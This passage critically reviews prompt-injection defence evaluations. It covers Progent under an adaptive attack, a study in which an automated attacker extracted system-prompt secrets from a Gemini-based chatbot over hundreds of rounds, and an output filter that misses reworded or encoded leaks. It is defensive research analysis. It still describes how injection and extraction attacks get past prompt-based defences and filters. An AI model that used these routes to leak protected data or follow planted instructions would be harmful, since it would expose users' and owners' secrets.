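Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the test was easy. The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, probably because the changes meant to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey the injected instructions. The researchers designed a single attack by hand with Progent in mind, but didn't revise it after each failure, as the attackers in the Google DeepMind study could. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly weak model, and each part of the test used only eight user tasks. The office tasks add nothing to the comparison, because attacks on them failed even without a defence.

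With Progent in this set-up, the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues develop security tools of the same general kind, but they acknowledge these limits and call the result preliminary. The Progent paper had reported similar attack success rates, of about 0.5% to 4.2%, in its own adaptive tests with GPT-4o.

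Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested defences for much longer in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. The attacks were direct, with an automated attacker sending messages to a chatbot that held three secrets in its system prompt. The attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and learned from the replies. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off.

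Each of the five defences that relied on instructions in the prompt or on screening the user's input eventually failed badly when used alone. The first failed after 39 rounds and the last after 277, or about 2,770 attempts. In most cases the attacker made almost no progress for a long time and then got nearly everything at once. One defence, which put security rules both before and after the rest of the prompt, had leaked only a scrap of text after 250 attempts, so a test that stopped there would have missed its later failure.

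These defences worked better together than their separate results suggest. Against the combined defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something, but none extracted any of the three secrets.

An output filter, ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt, did better still. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the runs they describe add up to 30,000. They attribute the result to the filter being a text search, which catches a match whatever arguments the attacker makes.

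That is true, but the zero covers only exact copies of the secrets, because the researchers detected leaks by searching replies for the same text that the filter blocks. If the model had reworded or encoded a secret, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The test shows that the filter stops exact copies, but that already follows from how the filter works, so the number of attacks adds little evidence. The lead researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends its products.

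A browser agent couldn't rely on such a filter. The chatbot's owner knew the three secrets in advance and never wanted them in a reply, but a browser agent's private data includes whatever is in the user's inbox that day, and the user may well want the agent to type some of it into a form. To distinguish a transfer the user wants from a theft, the software has to know where the data came from and who may receive it, as SPIDES does. The SPIDES test already let planted instructions control the model, so more tries would not have helped the attacker.
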